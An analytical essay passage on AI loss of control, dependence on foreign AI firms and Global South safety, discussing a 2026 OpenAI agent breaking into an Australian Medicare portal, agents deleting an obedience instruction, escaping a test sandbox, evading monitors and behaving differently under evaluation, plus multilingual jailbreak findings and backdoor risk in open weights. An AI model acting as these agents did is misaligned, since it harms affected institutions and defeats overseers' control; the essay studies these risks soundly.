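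A study would need about 5,000 people in each group to detect a fall of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, if answers varied as much as they did in Study 3. That is roughly four times as many as Hoes and Gilardi had. A smaller study could miss a modest distraction effect and seem to show that there was none.

To test for displacement in funding and official agendas, researchers would need budgets from before and after 2023, ideally with the applications that funders rejected. They could compare foundations that took up catastrophic risk with similar ones that did not, and ask programme officers what they would otherwise have funded. In ministries, they should count staff time. If Kenya moved two officials from enforcing data protection to testing frontier models and did not replace them, that would be displacement, even if every Kenyan in the survey said that both jobs mattered.

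## Whether loss of control is still speculative, and who would bear it

If Kenya moved two officials from data protection to testing frontier models and they found nothing, the distraction argument would be much easier to accept. Few organisations used AI agents when Singh and Vale made that argument, or even when Ali wrote of a "purported" existential risk in 2024, so there was little to observe. In June 2026, however, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company running it took weeks to notice.

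### The break-in at the Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct how an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Early on 19 June, the agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

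OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company told Australia four weeks later, at 2.42am on 10 September, by emailing an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived, three months after the break-in.

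The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the agent might also have compromised three other government systems. Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026), but he called the direct effects minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

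OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

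On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes Australia as requiring companies to report AI incidents, but the recommendation quoted in the article is only that the government "consider" such a requirement. Another recommendation concerns a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. Services Australia, which owned both the faulty portal and the unread inbox, helped carry out the review, and the government did not publish the findings. Ministers also plan a dedicated regulator and an AI safety law in 2027.

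### Control over the agent and dependence on its maker

OpenAI lost control of the agent in that it asked for research and the agent broke into systems to do it. The agent carried on after one agency had kept it out, and nobody at the company seems to have noticed for weeks. The same could have happened if OpenAI had its headquarters in Sydney. The misalignment was modest, since the agent was apparently still working on its assigned task and had only chosen means that nobody wanted. We don't need to suppose that it had goals of its own.

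What Australians knew, and when, depended on OpenAI. It had the record of what its agent had done, so a foreign company controlled when the Australian government heard about a break-in at its own health agency. The assurance about patients' records also came from OpenAI's review, though Albanese ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). If OpenAI had deliberately told the agent to break in, it would have had complete control of the agent, and Australia would have had a straightforward complaint about a foreign intruder.

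Some of the trouble was Australia's own. A foreign firm did not make the government take nine days to pass on an email.

Australia was also not OpenAI's customer in this case, so a better contract could not have protected it.

### Other incidents, and weaker oversight

The Medicare breach is one of a series of incidents. In September, OpenAI published six reports under a new disclosure framework, covering what *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (ABC News, 2026) calls unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient", according to the headline of *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). Four more reports followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical but did not discover or disclose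 them until months afterwards (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The October reports brought the total to 19 published cases, most of them from May or June.

Nineteen is tiny compared with billions of runs, but it includes only the cases OpenAI found and chose to publish. We can't tell from it how often agents misbehave, or whether OpenAI's agents are worse than those of companies that publish less.

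In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been set. AISI is a government body with nothing to sell, and the incident was embarrassing, so its report is harder to attribute to self-interest than one from a company that might benefit from making its AI sound powerful. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the paused tests.

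The institute's December findings are more worrying than any single incident. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked how easily a monitor, often another AI model, could catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected in May. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Testers had told the models to try, so this measures ability and shows little about how often a model would try unprompted. That is also getting harder to learn from tests, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. An early version of one leading model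 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### What would make a loss of control irreversible

Under the UN panel's broad definition, the Medicare breach probably counts as a loss of control, because for a time OpenAI could not reliably restrain its agent. It does not count under Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition, because control was easy to regain. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept any access. AISI paused its tests and later restarted most of them. Even an agent that deletes a line about obedience presumably still runs on a computer its developer can switch off.

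An irreversible loss of control would require far more than anything that happened in the Medicare case. The agent would have to keep itself running on machines whose owners wanted it gone, keep getting computing power, and survive a search by people who knew about it.

But the easy recovery in that case is not very reassuring, because the agent was not trying to stay. OpenAI does not seem to have stopped it. The run apparently ended by itself, and the company learned afterwards what had happened. An agent that was trying to stay would have had up to 54 days before anyone looked. This is why the decline in oversight matters more than the number of break-ins. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a similar point about the summer's incidents. AI companies quickly locked their systems down, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept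 up with what the systems can do.

A sceptic can fairly reply that small failures need not grow into large ones. Airlines prevent crashes by investigating near misses, and AISI's tests are presumably safer now than in the spring. But this depends on people finding and reporting near misses, which often took OpenAI months in 2026.

### Why the same damage would cost some countries more

Australia has an AI Safety Institute and a 24-hour cybersecurity centre, but the news still took nine days to get from an inbox to the prime minister's office. Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that African countries had computer incident response teams, but none had a dedicated AI safety institute or office. An email like OpenAI's might have sat unread for longer in Lusaka. An OpenAI executive also seems unlikely to apologise so promptly to the parliament of a country that buys very little from the company,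 though this is untested.

Singh and Vale argued that people in the South are more exposed to AI's harms, and Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues listed specific weaknesses. In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) apply these concerns to the tests used to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release. They argue that most of these tests assume Western conditions and can therefore miss ways a model could cause severe harm in Africa.

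Their clearest example is how much economic damage a disaster must cause before AI companies and American states count it as severe or catastrophic. These definitions influence what testers look for. The table compares the thresholds with the size of two African economies, counting the companies' "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion.

| Who set the threshold | Economic loss | Share of Kenya's GDP | Share of São Tomé and Príncipe's GDP |
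|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $200 billion | About 154% | About 24,000% |
| California and New York | $1 billion | About 0.8% | About 122% |
| Ireri and colleagues (proposal) | 5% of GDP | 5% ($6.5 billion) | 5% ($41 million) |

Ireri and colleagues point out that a $200 billion loss would be about 6% of Britain's GDP, which Britain could cover from reserves and borrowing, whereas Kenya has only about $10 billion in reserves. The example is a little odd, since it is hard to see how an AI system could do that much damage in a country that produces $130 billion a year. A $7 billion loss would be a better example, because it would be a national disaster in Kenya but fall far below the companies' threshold. The proposal also needs a small change, because 5% of American GDP is well over a trillion dollars, which would make the test for the United States looser than it is now. A company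 could fix this by applying whichever threshold is lower.

The physical conditions differ too. Only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, and the region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, against the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal coverage. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries, partly to make up for the shortage of health workers. A safety test in London may assume that a nurse has the time and the connection to overrule the system, but a nurse working alone during a power cut may have neither. Ireri and colleagues therefore want designs that fail safely even when nobody is watching.

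They don't think Africa has its own kind of misalignment. A model that learns to exploit a badly chosen target will exploit it "whether deployed in Lagos or London". But local conditions differ more from those in training in some places than in others, and unfamiliar conditions can expose a fault that was there all along. In one experiment, researchers moved a coin that an agent had been trained to reach, and the agent ran to the old spot. A fault that threatens everyone could therefore first appear in an African clinic.

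Ireri and colleagues did not run any tests, so their paper is an argument, and Iluobe and Selvan overstate the case when they write that it shows that evaluations "do not transfer reliably". The paper's historical example is the malaria campaign that began in 1955, which applied much the same strategy nearly everywhere and failed in Africa. The example is apt, but it is evidence about malaria rather than AI. The framework also counts only sudden harm that would not have happened without frontier AI. That is a sensible way to focus a testing budget, though it leaves out low wages and the slow growth of dependence.

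Poverty can also reduce exposure, because an AI agent cannot hack into records that a clinic keeps on paper. Ireri and colleagues answer that people without internet access still suffer when outsiders use AI to make decisions about them, or when false stories spread by radio. That is true, but being offline still protects people from hacking until a programme puts the clinic online.

The inequality also depends on the size of the disaster. It matters most for harm that only rich countries could recover from. If an AI system killed everyone, reserves and insurance would make no difference.

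### Safeguards in Yoruba, Hausa and Kiswahili

More direct evidence of unequal protection comes from comparing languages. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave the same models matched harmful requests in English and in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Models that refused in English often failed to refuse in the West African languages. Because the requests matched, the comparison isolates the effect of language fairly well.

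A larger collection supports this less directly. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, supported the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, for which 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave in African languages and in mixtures of languages. Reviewers kept 4,216 as verified and reproducible. This total shows that a few hundred people could find thousands of problems, which the developers could presumably have found first. Because the project set out to collect such cases, the total does not show that models fail more often in these languages than in English.

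These are mostly failures to stop people from misusing a model, and an agent could escape its operators' control in any language. The evidence bears on loss of control only if the monitors that watch agents also work worse outside English. That seems plausible, because many monitors are themselves language models, but a test of refusals can't show whether it's true. *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety*, a forum post written from experience of the Hausa context, argues that missing safeguards are both an immediate and a long-term problem, since rules made without Hausa speakers will have blind spots when the stakes are highest. There is good support for the claim about the immediate problem, while the claim about the long-term one is a reasonable guess.

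Africans take part in testing, but usually on terms set by others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines three multilingual safety projects and finds African participation "high in linguistic labour and low in infrastructural control". In one exercise, Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili results using Singapore's instruments. The testers found models that answered a harmful request with a disclaimer and then gave part of the instructions, but they had to report this under categories defined elsewhere. Only one of the three projects included risks that Africans had defined, through fraud and phishing tasks from Kenya. This division of labour looks much like the one in data labelling.

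Doing more of this work independently would cost money, though perhaps less than Ireri and colleagues suggest. They put the fees for a project that generates 50 million tokens (fragments of words) at up to $6,000 a month, but at their minimum price of $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $500. Hardware is the more serious obstacle, because the equipment needed to run the largest open-weight models costs between $40,000 and $300,000 even second-hand.

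### What the incidents change

It is too early to say what Southern governments and scholars make of this. Open Magazine, an Indian publication, covered the Medicare breach as soon as Albanese disclosed it, but its report doesn't show what Indian officials or scholars think. In July, two months before the disclosure, Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, wrote about the global safety agenda for Tech Policy Press. Orembo questioned the UN Secretary-General's claim that safety travels with the technology when countries align their tests, because it assumes that they already agree on what safety is. The Medicare breach does not resolve that objection, since another country could agree with Australians that the break-in was unsafe and still disagree about whether the midwife's knowledge or the moderator's wages are safety issues.

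The incidents most weaken the version of the distraction argument that treats loss of control as speculation. A temporary loss of control has now affected a public health agency, which makes it a present harm by the critics' own standards. Irreversible loss of control remains speculative. Critics can also cite part of the evidence in their favor, since OpenAI chose to run an agent without its usual safeguards and to give it a route to other people's computers.

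None of this shows that catastrophe should come first. No deaths have been reported from the Medicare breach. Ranking the risks still requires an estimate of how likely an irreversible loss is, and 19 incidents aren't enough to produce one, though they are a reason for anyone who had put the likelihood near zero to raise it somewhat.

The texts on dependence that don't mention loss of control were written before the incidents were disclosed. Leaving escaped agents out of a broad survey of AI's risks to Africa or Latin America in 2027 would be a more deliberate choice.

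The breach strengthens the sovereignty argument most. The argument's third premise was that systems may escape their makers' control and do damage across borders, and its supporters had previously relied mostly on hypothetical cases. The breach also shows how little say even a rich American ally has. Australia got an apology, a hearing and a task force only after the event, while supporters of the argument want countries to have a say beforehand. But because Australia is rich, its experience does little to support the claim that the South would suffer most, which still depends on what Ireri and colleagues infer from power cuts and reserves.

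Kenya's two officials now face a less stark choice between their old jobs and their new ones. Someone who can make a foreign company disclose what it did with clinic records could probably also make it disclose that its agent had broken into them.

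## Whether ending dependence on foreign firms would keep AI under human control

In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly a country can lose access to AI. On 12 June, a week before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable and Mythos, its two most advanced models, to any foreign person anywhere. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users in allied countries got no warning. Fable came back on 1 July, after officials had spent two weeks working to ensure what the commerce secretary called its "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

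This episode is a very strong example for critics of digital colonialism, but someone worried about losing control of AI could call it a success. The reported reason for the order was that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Within days, no customer could use the models. The order would not have applied to a state with its own copy of the models, and that copy would still have had the same weakness in its safeguards.

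Ending a dependence is therefore different from gaining control over a system, and the table lists the two separately. The last column applies only if the system has not copied itself elsewhere, because none of these remedies would be enough if it had.

| Remedy | Dependence it removes | Can anyone inspect the system better? | Correct it? | Stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data storage | Foreign reach over records, if the host is domestic too | Only its logs, if they stay in the country | No | Only by cutting off the data |
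| Local computing | Foreign cloud firms, but not chip makers | Logs, but not a closed model | No, if the model is closed | Yes, the local copy |
| Domestic model | The foreign developer | Yes, including its training | Yes, by retraining | Yes, unless others hold copies |
| Open-weight model, run locally | The developer's power to withdraw it | Yes, except its training | Partly, by fine-tuning | Yes, the local copy |
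| Joint bargaining | None, but it can improve the terms | If the terms include testing | If the supplier agrees | If the terms include a right to suspend |
| Refusal | The refused system | No | No | Yes, but only at home |

### What each remedy changes

Storing data locally does the least to keep AI under human control. In June 2025 Microsoft France's legal director told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent, according to a critic quoted by the House of Lords Library. France has since chosen to move its national health data platform from Microsoft to Scaleway, a French company, as Leistner (2026) reports in *France moves public health data from Microsoft to French cloud provider*. The move addresses foreign ownership, but storing the records teaches a company nothing about a model that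 reads them. Storage laws also leave the processing elsewhere. SAIIA notes that India requires local storage but still relies on American platforms for computing power. *Sovereign AI* (2025) sets a much higher standard, reserving the term "true data sovereignty" for exclusive domestic control over how a country collects, stores and uses data.

A storage law could help keep AI under human control if it also covered the logs of what an AI agent does. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI had those logs.

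Local computing lets a government shut an AI system down, but it doesn't let the government inspect a foreign firm's closed model, even one installed on its own premises. It also removes less dependence than it seems to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. According to the index, building national data centres to escape American clouds mostly shifts the exposure to another layer of American technology.

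A domestic model is in principle the best remedy, because its makers know what went into it and can train it again. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that Indian commentators debated a fund of $5 billion a year to build such models after the June order. That might pay for a few training runs, which Woodward and Rogoyski expect to cost between $1 billion and $3 billion each by late 2027. But a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, and they think no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

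A determined state can match last year's models, since the computing needed to reach a given level of capability halves roughly every eight months. Being behind is partly an advantage for keeping control, because a weaker model is worse at evading monitors. But that advantage is temporary. In 2027, last year's models will include the ones that broke into other people's systems in 2026. Local ownership doesn't prevent misalignment either, because engineers in New Delhi can reward the wrong behavior as easily as engineers in San Francisco.

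Whether joint bargaining would help keep AI under human control depends on what the states ask for. SAIIA thinks the BRICS countries regulate AI too differently to agree on a common rulebook but could still bargain together for chips. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that dependent states seek advance consultation, remedies and published criteria for restricting access. These demands secure supply, but they would not have helped Australia learn of the break-in any sooner. The same coalition could instead demand notice of incidents within days, or a right to test models before release. Those terms could protect countries that never bought the system, which no other remedy in the table can do.

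Bargains also require concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China to secure American help with a huge AI campus. Slobodian, in The Ideas Letter, imagines a "Silicon Bandung", named after the 1955 conference of newly independent Asian and African states, as a way to avoid choosing between total refusal and total domination. He counts Brazil's legal action against Elon Musk's X as a step towards it.

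Refusing AI also has defenders. Ben Kereopa-Yorke told the Brookings webinar that consent and contestation should be "fundamental, not optional", and consent means little unless people can refuse. A ministry that never installs an AI agent also avoids the risk of that agent cancelling its drug orders. But refusal does not protect against agents that other people run, and attackers have capable models whether or not a hospital uses AI. A hospital that refused to use AI for its own defence could be easier to break into, although Woodward and Rogoyski still regard patching, careful handling of passwords and monitoring as the main near-term defences.

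### A ministry that downloads its model

In *You cannot download a data centre* (2026), Reda Sadki of The Geneva Learning Foundation usefully defines sovereignty for health ministries as the ability to choose, leave and judge. Sadki thinks most developing countries can't have sovereignty over hardware but can still have it over models.

Suppose the health ministry whose agent orders medicines stops using the foreign firm's online service and downloads Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. At perhaps $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $2 million, before electricity, cooling and staff. Algeria has chosen a similar route for its public services, combining open-source models with national computing (Whitehead, 2026, *Algeria Approves Inter-Ministerial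 AI Roadmap Built on Sovereign Open-Source Models*).

The ministry can now do several things it couldn't do before:

- keep the same version for as long as it likes, whatever Moonshot, Beijing or Washington decides
- record everything the agent does and read the record without asking a supplier
- let nurses, universities or foreign experts test the model, including its internal workings
- retrain it to follow local medical practice or to remove a fault
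- switch off its own copy, and switch it on again after a repair

Users of open models seem to value much the same things. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own machines, finds that these users gain control over where the model runs and where their data goes. It also cites earlier work arguing that open releases rarely give more people control over profits or governance.

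Most of what the ministry still cannot know concerns how Moonshot made the model. The weights are a vast list of numbers, and nobody can tell from them which medical texts went into training or what the developer rewarded. Developers publish little that would help. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. The documentation for six families discussed choosing training data with safety in mind, in anything from a sentence or two to a dedicated section. The documentation for one reported testing the effects of tampering with the model. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Developers may have done these things without saying so, but a ministry deciding whether to connect the model to its drug supply can't assume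 they did.

The ministry also can't rule out a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The risk grows if the ministry downloads a version that a third party has modified, since any party in the chain could have added a backdoor.

The ministry also may not hear about faults that users find elsewhere. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, as "keep costs down" would be for an agent that orders medicines, and advises users to set explicit limits. An online supplier could add such limits for all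 its customers at once, but the ministry's own engineers have to write them for its copy.

Responsibility for safety therefore moves largely to the ministry. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) calls the usual problem with online services "authority without consequence", because the provider knows the model best but doesn't bear the full consequences of each decision. Downloading the model solves half of this problem by giving the ministry the authority along with the consequences, but most of the knowledge about the model stays in Beijing.

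The law could return some responsibility to the companies that distribute models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes making commercial distributors of open-weight models liable for foreseeable harm in proportion to their part in it, as the European Union's revised product liability rules suggest. But a ministry that downloads a free model from a company with no office in the country might still have no one it can sue.

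Jacaranda Health, a Nairobi-based service that answers text messages from pregnant women and new mothers, has partly ended its dependence on foreign firms. It taught Meta's open-weight Llama 3 to understand Swahili and trained it on more than a million health questions and answers. The model can now respond to about 70% of the messages, according to a case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, whose databases the service runs on. IDRC, a Canadian development funder, says that it and Google's foundation paid for the new version. Meta cannot take back the model, but the service would be in trouble if Amazon closed its account. The case study also says that automation lets Jacaranda's staff concentrate on urgent clinical questions. Having staff handle those questions would work equally well as a safeguard with a model from any country.

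### Open access without computers

Open models let outsiders test AI for safety, including researchers in countries that can't build their own. In a 2025 essay for Brookings, *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program finds that African researchers still depend on the models' developers, who alone decide which parts to share and with whom. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, told Chege that requests for access met with scepticism. Dounia is also at ILINA, so this is one colleague's experience, though a plausible one.

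Governments can also restrict access. Chege cites a January 2025 US rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models. It exempted 18 allies, none of them African. China's large role in African technology could also have counted against African applicants for a licence. The rule is weaker evidence than it appears, because it covered closed models, not open-weight ones, and the US government rescinded it that May, before its main obligations took effect. But the June 2026 order at first exempted no allies, which bore out the worry that a government could cut off access.

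Chege's broad definition of open access includes access through a developer's own servers, which leaves researchers much more dependent on the developer than downloading a model does. A researcher who has downloaded a model can keep testing it even if the developer changes its policy, though the developer still decides whether to release another.

However, the essay reports that in a study of data scientists who use Zindi, an African platform, only 1% had a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, on their own premises. Another 4% paid for cloud GPUs, mostly with budgets of no more than $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits, so a licence to inspect Kimi K3 would be of little use to them. Sub-Saharan countries also average 87 blackouts a year, against one in North America.

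Two of the figures need care. Chege writes that $1,000 buys about two hours a day on one older Nvidia chip, the A100. Over a month, that is nearly $17 an hour, several times the usual price, so the study's figure may be for a machine with several chips. The essay also puts the cost of an A100 at 22% of GDP per head in South Africa, 69% in Senegal and 75% in Kenya. But 75% of Kenya's GDP per head is less than $2,000, and a new A100 costs around $10,000 or more. Either the percentages refer to a cheaper chip or the true percentages are several times higher.

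Chege suggests that African researchers share computers through research networks and seek development money by showing how unsafe AI could ruin health or education projects. Chege also suggests they become so good at testing AI in African languages that developers offer them access to models in return. That could work, but it could also leave Africans supplying linguistic labour on other people's terms, as in the multilingual testing projects where Kenya used Singapore's instruments. Chege accepts that open access alone can't give African countries a meaningful part in governing AI safety, and wants them to negotiate for model access in international agreements.

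### The dispute over more developers

If these remedies succeed, more people will own, modify and perhaps build powerful AI. People disagree about whether that would make loss of control less likely.

One argument that ending dependence would help is that a few firms that control everyone's AI could abuse their position, and so could a government that controls the firms. Another is that open models allow outside scrutiny. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier. In July 2026 a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mozilla argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. These companies have commercial reasons to say so. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anybody who runs a model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were pressing the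 opposite case about Chinese open-weight models in Washington that same week, also have a commercial interest because they sell closed models.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the benefits of openness depend on whether the people examining a model have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Given Chege's figures, much of this scrutiny would still come from rich countries, though not necessarily from the developer's own.

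The first argument against is that users of an open-weight model can train away its safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that this may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that users can delete the code that blocks harmful requests, or study the model for weaknesses that similar closed models share. When British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated company network to break into, its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, completed it in six or seven of ten. Some people who run open-weight models will be careless, and a few will want the models to escape.

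A second worry is that limits on AI would be harder to agree on if more countries built their own models. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China. If governments decided that some kind of training was too dangerous, they could enforce a ban much more easily with two countries and a few firms than with twenty national champions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety standards among developers of open models are already uneven.

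Both sides are partly right, because they are often talking about different things. A ministry that runs a downloaded model adds no competitor at the frontier, and a ban on dangerous training wouldn't need its agreement. A state that spends $100 billion to build its own frontier developer adds a competitor and gives its government a reason to refuse such a ban. The worry about limits is therefore a good argument against building new frontier developers, but a poor one against a clinic running a model on its own server. The worry about safeguards applies to the developer that publishes the weights, since a ministry's decision to use them changes very little.

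Restricting access could also create the rivals it is meant to prevent. The United States once degraded the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China responded by building their own satellite systems, on which they spent tens of billions of dollars combined. Woodward and Rogoyski expect frontier AI to follow the same pattern. The Indian debate over a national fund began within days of the June order. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that closing access to open models mostly moves the danger to places that are harder to see. The paper proposes regulating chips instead, because they are physical objects and much harder to copy than files.

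Under that proposal, chips would carry certified safety features, and regional authorities in the Global South would help verify them. This would make a common limit easier to enforce without depriving anyone of a model. But it would also put a mechanism in the ministry's data centre that could restrict how the ministry uses its chips. If only the US government controlled that mechanism, the ministry would again be subject to foreign control, so the regional authorities would need real power over the system as well as the right to inspect it.

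### Remedies that serve both aims

The most useful remedies, such as containment, don't depend on who owns the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, separating it from other networks, making its permissions revocable and watching for signs that it is running out of control. The ministry could let the agent propose cancelling an insulin order but require a pharmacist to approve the cancellation. This rule would protect patients from a misaligned model and from a supplier that changed its model without notice.

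Woodward and Rogoyski say that any organisation can practise containment on its own machines, which is true but a little optimistic. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A health ministry with three engineers shouldn't expect to do better, but it could give its agent far fewer resources than OpenAI gave its models.

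Independent testing also serves both aims. A government that can test a model has grounds to reject a bad contract, and it may find a dangerous fault that the developer missed. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost at tens of millions of dollars a year. One per cent of the fund proposed in India would provide $50 million. Smaller countries could share a testing centre, which would also give some of the researchers Chege describes access to scarce chips.

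Joint bargaining can connect the two aims. Southern states could offer to respect a common limit on dangerous training in return for guaranteed access to useful models, prompt notice of incidents and a vote on the limit itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promised peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. Those states have long complained that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain, so Southern states would be wise to ask for the access and the vote first.

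Finally, a ministry needs to be able to manage without the system. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to rehearse switching from a foreign service to a local fallback. For medicines, some rehearsals should use no AI at all. If purchasing staff can still order a month's drugs by telephone and spreadsheet, the ministry can keep clinics stocked even after it drops an AI supplier that raises its prices or switches off an agent that has started cancelling orders.
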